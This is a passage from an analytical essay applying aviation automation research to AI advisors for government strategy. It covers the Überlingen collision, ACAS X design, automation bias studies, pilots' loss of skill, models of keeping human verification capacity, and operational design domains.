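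The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and both aircraft descended. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, records that the 757's pilot switched off the autopilot about two seconds after TCAS's first instruction. Fourteen seconds after that instruction, TCAS told the 757's crew to descend faster. Thirteen seconds before the impact, the crew reported to Zurich that they were descending, which left the controller very little time to act. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

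The aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller instead. BFU found that the regulations and instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The pilots' guide called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, and a pilot could reasonably take this to mean that the controller came first. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for civil aviation, gave TCAS instructions precedence over controllers' instructions.

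TCAS can reverse an instruction from climb to descend, or vice versa, and it should also have done so at Überlingen to match what the Tupolev was already doing. The Tupolev had the lower identification number, so its unit was responsible for starting the reversal. But that unit projected the Tupolev's path as if its crew were obeying the order to climb. Until the final few seconds, this projection indicated that the aircraft would miss each other, so the unit did not issue a reversal.

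Giving the 757 priority would probably not have helped, because the logic allowed a reversal only when the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart vertically, and these two stayed within 100 feet of each other as they descended together. The designers had added that condition to prevent reversals just as two aircraft were crossing in altitude.

Like the safety case for MCAS, the logic depended on a false assumption about what pilots would do, and it failed when a reversal was most useful. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, later estimated that more than 50 times a year in European airspace, one crew flew against its instruction and the system did not issue a necessary reversal. It expected this to cause a collision about once every four years. European researchers proposed checking whether the aircraft was following its instruction and removing the 100-foot condition.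 Kuchar and Drumm found that, together, these changes would have produced a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority.

### How ACAS X weighs its advice

The designers of a newer system, ACAS X, built uncertainty about pilots into the calculation. TCAS relies on many hand-written rules. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that ACAS X instead looks up its advice in a table that a computer has optimised in advance.

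The table comes from a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends by chance on the current state and the action taken. Here a state covers the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and the actions are the possible instructions, including none. For each state *s* and action *a*, the expected cost is:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s′*)

The first term is the immediate cost of the action. The sum runs over the possible next states *s′*, multiplying the chance of reaching each by *V*(*s′*), the lowest expected cost from there on. Near collisions have a very high cost and instructions a low one, with additional costs for reversing an instruction or requiring a faster climb.

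Suppose, with invented figures, that ACAS X assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a near collision and 10 points to an instruction. If the risk of a near collision is 1 percent with no instruction and 0.1 percent with an instruction to climb, the expected penalty is 100 points without the instruction and 20 with it, so ACAS X would advise the climb. If the risks are 0.05 percent and 0.01 percent, the expected penalties are 5 and 11 points, so it would give no instruction.

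The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where the penalty for each outcome is known, and works backwards one step at a time until it has a table of the best action for every state. The model can have up to 10 million states, but the calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. Once a second in flight, ACAS X estimates which states the aircraft could be in and uses the table to choose an action.

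When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the best action can be to wait, because it may become clear within a few seconds which one will end up higher. An earlier instruction might be wrong and need reversing. This result surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. The model also includes a wide range of delays in pilots' responses, so a good instruction has to work whether the pilot responds promptly or slowly.

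In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47 percent compared with TCAS and produced 40 percent fewer alerts. But it produced 38 percent more alerts than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. The designers had not explicitly modelled those approaches, so good average performance did not guarantee good advice there.

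The method also needs someone to decide how many unnecessary alerts are worth accepting to avoid one collision. People can argue about the figure, but nobody on either aircraft wants to collide. Ministers may disagree much more deeply about how bad a war would be compared with a concession, and an advisor that minimises expected cost would have to use somebody's judgement of that.

### How often pilots comply

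Kuchar and Drumm examined radar data on climb instructions around Boston in 2005 and 2006, after TCAS had gained precedence. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* describes a study of radar data from nine million flight hours. The EUROCONTROL presentation *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020) gives results by type of instruction. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries.

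| Source | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kuchar and Drumm | Radar, climb instructions | 13% flown as TCAS assumes, 63% in the right direction but too slowly or weakly, 24% in the opposite direction |
| Drozdowski and Michalski | Radar, all instructions | 38% followed, 58% not followed or flown in the opposite direction |
| *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* | Radar, climb and descend instructions | Never more than 30% followed, up to 22% flown in the opposite direction |
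| EUROCONTROL and IATA | Pilots' own reports | 15% not followed, 6% flown in the opposite direction |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies covered different instructions and used different definitions. Some of the gap between the radar data and the survey probably comes from pilots who responded, but too gently to count. According to FlightGlobal's account of the European analysis, about half of pilots did not reach the required vertical speed after a climb or descend instruction. Across all instructions, compliance had improved 12 seconds after the instruction began, although pilots were still flying almost a third incorrectly. But pilots often flew climb and descend instructions incorrectly however long they lasted.

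Pilots who ignore TCAS often have an understandable reason. In the survey, the main reason was that they could see the other aircraft. TCAS also issues most of its US instructions during normal, safe operations, such as when two aircraft pass 500 feet apart as planned. A pilot who has received several unnecessary instructions may well be right to doubt the next one.

A crew can be right about the traffic it sees and still break the coordination the other crew depends on. Pilots can also misjudge what they see, or look at the wrong aircraft. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its study can't directly establish how much poor compliance reduces safety. But opposite responses recreate the situation at Überlingen, so their frequency is worrying.

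Manufacturers have responded partly by relying less on pilots' judgement and handling. One Airbus function reduces unnecessary instructions in busy airspace. Another links TCAS to the flight director and autopilot, so the pilot can follow guidance bars or let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. In an emergency with a clear goal and only seconds to act, letting automation carry out the last step may be safer than leaving it to a person.

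### Suggested flight plans

Pilots have reason to doubt TCAS when it interrupts safe flights. They may scrutinize a recommendation much less if it looks reasonable. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested this with 30 airline pilots who had to change a route because of bad weather.

The pilots used one of three versions of a planning tool. The first let them sketch their own routes on a map and calculated the consequences, such as fuel use. The second also let them set limits, for instance on turbulence, and ask the computer for a route within those limits. The third did all this but began by suggesting its own route.

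The researchers included a case in which the computer suggested a poor route because its weather model left out things an experienced pilot would consider. Pilots who received the suggestion automatically were more likely to choose a poor route, although they had the same map and could have sketched a different one. In a 1997 paper on this work, Smith, McCoy and Layton reported a 30 percent increase in inappropriate choices compared with the other versions.

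An early suggestion seems to have influenced how people read the weather as well as which route they preferred. This is more troubling than laziness because telling pilots to check a plan may not solve it. Pilots who have already accepted the plan's assumptions about the weather may check it and find nothing wrong.

The computer could still calculate fuel and search for routes much faster than a pilot, and the second version kept these benefits while letting the pilot define the problem first. The timing of advice may therefore matter as much as its quality.

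### Icing displays

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared displays with recommendations more directly in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. They chose icing because it can require opposite responses. If ice on the wings causes a stall, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If ice makes the tail stall, the usual remedy is to pull back and reduce power, so a pilot who misidentifies the problem can make it worse.

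Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where ice was building up, and the third had a command display that recommended what to do with the controls. The experimenters deliberately made the aids wrong on some approaches.

Both aids helped pilots when they were accurate, but when the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than the group with no aid. The harm was greater with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

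This is fairly strong evidence that bad advice can leave a person worse off even when they are free to disregard it. All the pilots could go by the feel and movement of the simulated aircraft, yet wrong advice still replaced some of their own judgement. The groups were small, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. TCAS, which gives instructions, seems to be a justified exception. With 20 seconds left, two crews working out their own manoeuvres from a traffic display could easily choose the same direction, and neither crew can solve that problem alone. Coordinated instructions solve it. Status displays are more useful when one person is making the decision and has time to interpret the facts.

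### A false engine fire

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) asked 25 airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits to fly simulated trips during which the automation sometimes failed. Some failures were silent. For example, the automation might not load a new altitude or radio frequency correctly, although other displays showed the mistake. The pilots missed about 55 percent of these failures.

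The experimenters also triggered a false message that an engine was on fire. The engine's instruments stayed normal and none of the other fire warnings appeared. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down.

Shutting down the engine on a doubtful warning may be cautious, since an airliner can fly on one engine but an engine fire can destroy it. The pilots also knew that no one could die in a simulator. But their choice went against their own standard, because they had indicated in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not justify a shutdown.

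About two-thirds of them also later recalled at least one supporting sign of fire that had not been there. Staff may therefore be sincere but wrong when their organisation asks how carefully they checked a machine's advice.

The researchers told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt personally accountable did check more and make fewer mistakes, but they may have been more careful to begin with. This weakens the case for relying on a named "captain", as the Open University Business School proposes for firms using AI. Naming someone establishes who is responsible for a decision but may do little to make that person check the advice.

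A second person doesn't necessarily help either. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the work with two-pilot crews in 2001, automation bias persisted. Neither training about the bias nor on-screen prompts to verify information had a measurable effect.

### When the final decision protects against bad advice

Pilots in the fire experiment accepted a warning they should have questioned, while many crews reject TCAS instructions they should follow. The pilot flying on flight 447 may have made both mistakes at once, by following the guidance bars and discounting a correct stall warning. Leaving the final action to a person lets them reject bad advice, but also good advice, and doesn't by itself help them tell the two apart.

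Whether an aid helps on average depends on how often it is wrong and how much it changes people's mistakes. Let *u* be the error rate without the aid, *r* the rate when the aid is right, *w* the rate when it is wrong, and *p* the share of cases in which it is wrong. The aid reduces errors overall only if:

*p* < (*u* − *r*) / (*w* − *r*)

Suppose people make mistakes in 20 percent of cases when working alone, 5 percent when given correct advice, and 60 percent when given incorrect advice. The aid then reduces mistakes as long as it is wrong less than 27 percent of the time. If people defer more, so that incorrect advice leads to mistakes in 80 percent of cases, the limit falls to 20 percent. These figures are invented, but Sarter and Schroeder did find that people performed better with correct advice than with none, and worse with incorrect advice.

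Defenders of AI advisors are right that imperfect advice can still be well worth having. It is fair to compare it with the work of unaided ministers and staffs, who also make plenty of mistakes. But this comparison counts all errors equally, even though advice tends to fail in unusual situations, where people are also less able to notice the failure and a mistake may do more harm.

A person's final say is most useful when they have evidence that doesn't come from the aid, the knowledge to interpret it and time to use it. The pilots in the fire experiment had other instruments but gave them too little weight. A minister may be in a harder position if an AI system has also selected and summarised the evidence. The minister could check the recommendation against the summary for inconsistencies, but that wouldn't show whether the summary had left something out.

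The type of advice matters for AI advisors too. One that sets out troop movements or economic data gives ministers a display, while one that ranks their options gives a recommendation. Under time pressure, ministers can end up treating that recommendation as an instruction, even if the rules allow them to ignore it. None of these pilots was dealing with a language model, which can also argue for its recommendation. A persuasive argument could make bad advice either easier to examine or harder to resist.

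The flight-planning experiment suggests an easy safeguard for decisions that aren't urgent. Leaders can record their own view of the situation before they see the machine's recommendation.

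## Keeping the skill to work without automation

Recording a view before seeing the machine's recommendation helps only if the person can still form a useful one. That ability is retained skill, the last of the four conditions. Automation tends to wear away the skills people need when it fails, which has worried pilots and engineers for decades.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by. Her argument goes roughly like this:

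1. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable. They leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, along with the job of watching the system and taking over if it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill at the controls and enough knowledge to diagnose the fault. Both fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching may be a beginner again. When a reading looks odd, a beginner can't easily tell whether the process is faulty or the last correction was clumsy.
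3. Takeovers usually happen when something has gone wrong, so they demand more skill than normal running.
4. Automation therefore removes the practice that its human backup depends on. The better it works, the less practice the backup gets.

Watching doesn't make up for this. Even highly motivated people can't stay focused on a display for much more than half an hour when little happens on it. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

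She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that operators had learned by running them manually and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have.

Deliberate practice can maintain skills that people used to keep up through their work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. She knew of one plant where operators switched to manual at night unless a manager was there. But somebody has to pay for practice that used to come free with the job. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

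Bainbridge applied the argument to advice as well. Operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in being "intelligent", as she put it. A minister who personally approves every AI recommendation makes decisions all day but may get very little practice at the analysis behind them.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

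Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, separately tested hand-flying and the thinking that goes with it. Sixteen volunteer Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator while the researchers varied the automation.

The pilots still flew well by hand, although only two of the 16 even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. When all 16 flew the arrival that way, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. The researchers found no significant effect of automation on performance in that phase.

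The pilots had more trouble when they had to keep track of the flight themselves, which Casner told Inside Science was "flat-out intellectual work". Without the flight management computer, they navigated by radio beacons, which none of them practised. Nearly all still remembered how to tune a beacon and fly to it. But four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

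The researchers also gave the pilots false airspeed readings, much like the failure on Air France 447. All 16 said something was wrong, but 15 still followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but half the pilots set the warning off at least four times before they solved the problem. Those who reported practising with puzzling instruments did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

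Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills by actively following what the automation does. That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 pilots can't establish that wandering attention caused the skills to fade.

The study also can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before their years with automation. Another limit is that the experimenters' co-pilot kept quiet about mistakes that a real colleague would probably have pointed out. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them from flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills lasted, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations got significantly worse.

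Larger studies found a greater decline in hand-flying skill itself. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had 66 pilots fly a Boeing 737 simulator with one engine out and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. Examiners rated 22 percent of the pilots as tolerable but weak, although none had failed the licence check just beforehand. Recent hand-flying affected their performance more than long-term hand-flying experience did, particularly in holding airspeed.

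In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) compared how precisely 126 randomly selected airline pilots, captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots were less precise, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours did.

These results are more compatible with Casner's than they seem. Casner and colleagues counted fairly large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, while the larger studies measured finer control. Experienced pilots probably lose some precision without forgetting how to fly. Bainbridge had expected the fine points of timing and strength of response to deteriorate first.

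Pilots may also be poor judges of their own rustiness. Gillen (2010) found in *Diminishing Skills?* that 30 airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for their licence. The pilots had rated their skills more highly than their flying justified.

### What these comparisons can't show

Ebbatson compared pilots who already differed in how much they flew by hand. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, so their skill could be a cause of the practice as well as a result of it.

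Comparisons between fleets are also hard to interpret, because the pilots differ in more than recent practice. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past month. The first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. Seven captains and two first officers strayed further from the approach path than licensing standards allow. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy.

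Haslbeck and Hoermann's four groups help separate the effects of rank and fleet. The study is good evidence that pilots need recent practice, but weaker evidence that automation reduced their practice, because short-haul crews also use autopilots and long-haul crews would make few landings even without one.

An airline could test this by randomly assigning pilots to do more or less hand-flying for several months and measuring their skills before and after.

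### What regulators did

In January 2013, before that experiment, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* reported a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low.

Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand and had not established whether its advice had led them to do so more. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90 percent of flight time. According to PBS, two of the nine airlines that the auditors visited discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions.

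Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, US airline pilots may fly a type of aircraft only if they have made three take-offs and landings in it, or in a simulator, in the past 90 days. Pilots who fall short must make three more under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The rule ensures some recent practice at take-offs and landings, but it doesn't require pilots to navigate without the computer or diagnose a false instrument, the tasks Casner's pilots struggled with.

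The FAA went further in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). By then it had added several hand-flown exercises to required training, including one on unreliable airspeed to address a training gap exposed by Air France 447. It advised airlines to assess hand-flying in every course and to let pilots practise with the flight director off. But it told them to avoid quotas, such as 10 hours of hand-flying a month, unless they had scientific evidence for the figure. That is reasonable, since none of these studies establishes how much practice is enough, but it leaves airlines without a target for checking their pilots' practice.

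European airlines' policies on hand-flying still vary widely. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) describes some airlines that require full automation except during take-off and landing, and others that encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. The bulletin recommends hand-flying practice but doesn't require it. EASA is warier than the FAA of extensive hand-flying on normal flights.

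Practising manual flying on passenger flights can expose people to the weakness that the practice is meant to fix. Ebbatson describes an A321 crew returning to Nottingham East Midlands who chose to fly the approach by hand in fairly good weather. The approach became unstable, the aircraft landed heavily and its tail struck the runway. Investigators found that the pilot's manual skill was inadequate. Simulators avoid this risk, but they cost money.

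### Why a better checker can weaken its backup

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why an organisation might choose not to protect its people's skills even if it understands Bainbridge's argument.

In their model, people and an automated checker look for the same kind of error, such as a fault in a piece of software. Each contributes evidence, and the contributions add up:

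*d′*² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*

Here *d′* measures how clearly errors stand out from correct work. The 0.25 is what people manage without specialist training, *K* is their specialist skill, and *G* is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails. If people accept false alarms on 5 percent of correct work, they detect a share of errors equal to Φ(*d′* − 1.645). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability.

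Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty of it. Suppose staff have a skill of 0.48 and training would add one more unit. According to the formula, the training would raise detection from about 53 to 64 percent with a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), but only from 99.3 to 99.5 percent with a strong one (*G* = 16). It would add about 16 percentage points to detection while the checker was down, but if the checker seldom fails, that benefit may not justify the training.

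Gan and Gan calculated how much skill an organisation would keep if it wanted to minimise its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors.

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Skill (*K*) | Detection while checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
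| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation using values that Gan and Gan chose, not from measurements of a real organisation. The simulated failure also comes after a long period of normal operation, when the reserve of skill is at its lowest.

The organisation in the model lets the skill go even though it foresees the loss and every missed error counts against it. This is a good decision by the organisation's own criteria. Averaged over working and failed periods, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the strong checker and 15.0 percent with the weak one. People who think leaders should rely heavily on a good AI advisor can fairly cite this result.

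The average is less reassuring if the worst errors come when the checker is down. During failures, the strong-checker organisation misses 41.3 percent of errors, compared with 23.0 percent for the weak-checker one. A government might therefore prefer to guarantee a minimum level of unaided performance. In the model, keeping enough skill to detect at least half of all errors during any failure would raise the strong-checker organisation's costs by about 15 percent. That organisation could also flag more work as wrong during a failure. Accepting false alarms on 20 percent of correct work instead of 5 percent would raise its initial detection rate from 21.5 to 50.6 percent without any extra skill.

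The incentive to cut training can reverse if a better tool makes expert interpretation more valuable. The model also assumes that people recognise the failure. An advisor whose errors go unnoticed would be a harder case, because staff wouldn't know they needed to rely on their own skill.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining staff after the automation fails can't help with decisions the organisation has to make before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which people need a skill level of 1, lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure begins. The organisation has to make four decisions before then.

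| Decision | Skill if they start at 1 | Skill if they start at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

Dividing the required skill by the share that survives all three losses gives the starting level, 1/0.9³ = 1.372. If training took ten periods to have an effect, the starting level would be 1/0.9⁹, or about 2.58. The loss rate and delay are hypothetical. Staff would need a smaller reserve if they regained skill by working unaided during the failure, or if qualified help arrived early.

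### Doctors and programmers

There is less evidence about analytical work, which is closer to strategy than flying or software checks are. Gan and Gan regard a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues as the closest observation. After doctors at several medical centres began using AI to help them find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study measured unaided performance directly, but it was observational, so the drop may reflect differences between patients or less effort by doctors when the AI was off.

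Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment on people learning to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. As Gan and Gan report it, AI assistance could affect how well people learned, and the effect varied with how they used the AI. The experiment was about acquiring a skill, so it can't show how quickly experts lose one, but it bears on Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. Junior analysts who start their careers with an AI advisor may never develop the judgement that their seniors risk losing.

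Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that both things are happening to people who supervise AI, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They want employers to adopt procedures that preserve staff expertise. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, are more cautious about applying the older research to offices, because much of it concerns physical tasks in emergencies. They still expect office workers to lose knowledge of processes they no longer carry out, but present this as a hypothesis to test.

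None of this work measures strategic judgement, so the best reason to expect it to fade is indirect. Strategic judgement is mostly thinking, and in the pilot studies, thinking skills declined more than skill at handling the controls.

### What would count as practice for strategy?

Most ministers never had the skills of a professional analyst, so they can't lose them by relying on AI. Their staff, who frame problems, weigh sources and draft options, are more likely to lose these skills. A government might therefore concentrate on keeping a group of people who can do this work without AI. Ministers would still need enough judgement to question what the group told them.

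War games, in which people play the rival sides in a simulated conflict, are an obvious way to practise. The armed forces already have to prepare for tasks that, as MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) notes, soldiers may never perform for real. Organisers could switch the AI advisor off halfway through a game, or feed it a false report and see which players notice. The pilots' experience suggests that the organisers shouldn't warn players beforehand.

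War games are a weaker source of feedback. Engineers can check a flight simulator against a real aircraft, but a referee's decision about how a rival government would respond to a blockade is just another opinion. Players could become good at predicting the referee rather than the rival government. Bainbridge's advice for simulators also applies to war games. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies, such as looking for evidence against the favoured explanation. An annual game would also be too infrequent if strategic thinking fades the way pilots' navigation skills do.

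Analysts could get more regular practice by doing a fixed share of their ordinary work, perhaps one assessment in ten, without the AI advisor and then comparing their version with the machine's. This uses real material and mainly takes time. But Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it succeeds. If the machine's answer is the only feedback, analysts may learn to imitate it, so they also need to check their assessments against what happened.

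Strategic results can take years to appear, and people may never agree on what caused them. Analysts can get faster feedback by making forecasts with a date and a clear outcome, such as whether a parliament will ratify a treaty by June. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the parliament ratifies the treaty by June and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, the average would give some idea of whether unaided judgement was holding up, though it wouldn't show whether the treaty was worth having.

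### Measuring it

Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that experts have already verified, then testing how many of those errors people find without the automated checker. To create such a test, an intelligence agency could remove a contradictory report from a briefing or attribute a claim to the wrong source. The test also has to include sound briefings, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

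Such tests need many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 flawed and 100 sound cases wouldn't be enough to reliably detect the loss of skill over a single period in their model. An agency would have to combine results from many analysts or wait longer between tests. It would also learn only about the kinds of error it had thought to plant.

Nuclear regulators combine required practice with testing. According to Gan and Gan, US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and those who don't must complete 40 supervised hours before they return. Operators also take an operating test every year. Gan and Gan propose the same structure for people who check automated work, with the minimum amount of practice based on how well they need to perform. That minimum would be harder to set for strategy, where people disagree about what good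 performance is.

Gan and Gan accept that an organisation using AI advice may need only a small reserve, or none, if it can safely delay the decision or get independent expertise in time. A second AI advisor might count as independent, but not if it relies on the same mistaken material as the first.

Practice also won't fully prepare a government's staff to check an AI advisor that was adopted because it judges better than they do. When the two disagree, a minister has to decide which to follow. Bainbridge thought that checking this kind of computer was an impossible task, because the operator had no good basis for deciding which answer to accept. Practised analysts could still catch a missing report or a false factual assumption, but they might be much less able to tell whether an unfamiliar strategy was brilliant or wrong.

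Whatever practice a government chooses, it should test its analysts before they come to depend on the AI advisor. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their pilots, and the FAA couldn't determine how much hand-flying pilots were doing.

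## An operating envelope for strategic AI advice

Testing analysts without their AI advisor shows a government how well its staff would manage alone, but the government also needs to know when it can rely on the advisor. Pilots can look up an autopilot's limits in the flight manual. Critics of the autopilot comparison argue that nobody could write such a manual for a strategic AI advisor, because strategy has no bounded set of conditions in which to test the advisor. They are mostly right about the largest questions, such as whether to risk a war, but those questions contain smaller ones that people can bound fairly well.

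### Operational design domains

Engineers who build AI for vehicles specify its operating envelope as an operational design domain, the conditions in which they designed it to work. The term comes from automated driving, and the engineering society SAE defines it in standard J3016. For example, a carmaker might design a system for motorways in dry weather. On a snowy village street, that system would be outside its domain even if every part worked.

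Shipping and railways have adapted the idea, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). In driving, the operational design domain describes conditions for the whole automated system. European aviation guidance calls this the operational domain and uses "operational design domain" for a more detailed description covering only the AI component. Engineers need the extra detail to choose training data and judge whether the data cover enough situations.

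In its March 2024 guidance, EASA defines the domain by a set of parameters, the range of each, and how often different values occur within that range. Ranges can depend on one another, so permitted speeds might change with altitude. To make a domain usable, engineers have to name the parameters, test the system across their ranges, and add a way to detect inputs outside them.

EASA wants this monitoring to cover the distribution of inputs as well as their range. Suppose engineers test a landing camera mostly in clear weather, with a few foggy approaches, and an airline then uses it at a foggy airport. Each approach may be within the tested range of visibility, but the camera's average score in testing no longer indicates how well it will do there. For similar reasons, EASA says a function approved for one airport may need a new approval for another. Its guidance covers only models that stop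 learning before approval.

In November 2025 EASA moved from issuing guidance to proposing rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the agency was inviting comments for three months on its first regulatory proposal for AI, which responds to the EU's AI Act. EASA hopes to extend the framework to more areas of aviation later. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the operational domain among the proposal's main subjects.

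The rules do not yet cover the large language models behind many AI advisors. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present. EASA (2026) still listed large language models among the "emerging technologies" it planned to discuss at an event that September.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers advice. Its lowest level includes AI that helps a person choose an action, while the person makes every decision and carries it out. A strategic AI advisor works in the same way. EASA still expects the developers of such a system to define its domain, which bears on the argument that aviation sets too strict a standard for advice.

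The agency adjusts its demands to the risk. It told regulators in 2026 that a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. But the 2024 guidance ruled out, for now, any AI component that would need either of the two most rigorous development processes, which aviation uses where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. How strict the demands on an AI advisor on war should be again depends on whether its users actually catch its mistakes.

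### A written domain for collision avoidance

Werner and colleagues worked out a domain for PYCASX, a research system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. It is derived from ACAS X, whose table of precalculated advice is hard to fit on certified aircraft computers, and uses neural networks to compress the table. One network advises on climbing and descending. These are some of the conditions for which its designers intend it:

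| Variable | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Vertical speed of each aircraft | Up to 5,000 feet per minute, up or down |
| Difference in altitude | Up to 10,000 feet |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | 0 to 60 seconds |
| Vertical speed the pilot's aircraft must be able to reach | At least 2,000 feet per minute |
| Pilot's reaction time | 0 seconds |
| Error in satellite positions | None |

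The limits are consistent with one another. Two aircraft, one climbing and the other descending at 5,000 feet per minute, close a 10,000-foot gap in 60 seconds, so the network doesn't need to handle a larger gap. The system receives both aircraft's positions and speeds, so a monitor could continuously check most of the limits in the table.

Two of the entries are unrealistic. One assumes that pilots react in zero seconds, a figure Werner and colleagues took from earlier research, while TCAS allows five seconds. The other assumes perfect satellite positions, because large errors are rare at high altitude. Werner and colleagues also couldn't yet say how often most values would occur, because developers still have to collect the necessary data. But the table makes these assumptions easy to find and dispute.

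A harder problem is a variable that nobody thought to include. EASA uses "novelty" for data that seem to be inside the domain but would fall outside it if engineers had described the situation properly. PYCASX assumes no coordination between the two aircraft. Suppose another system has just told the other crew to climb. PYCASX could tell its own pilot to climb too, the reverse of Überlingen, where both aircraft descended. Every value in the table could still be within its range, so a monitor that checked only those variables would not detect the problem.

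### Whether to match a mobilisation

A government might learn that a rival is calling up reservists and moving brigades towards their shared border, and ask its AI advisor whether to mobilise as well.

Some of the variables are easy to name and measure. Analysts can count trains and vehicles in satellite images, and the general staff knows roughly how long its own mobilisation takes. If the rival needs at least ten more days to prepare an attack and the government needs six to mobilise, it can wait four days before deciding. Planners can test these estimates against exercises and past troop movements, and they can tell when a movement is larger than any they have studied.

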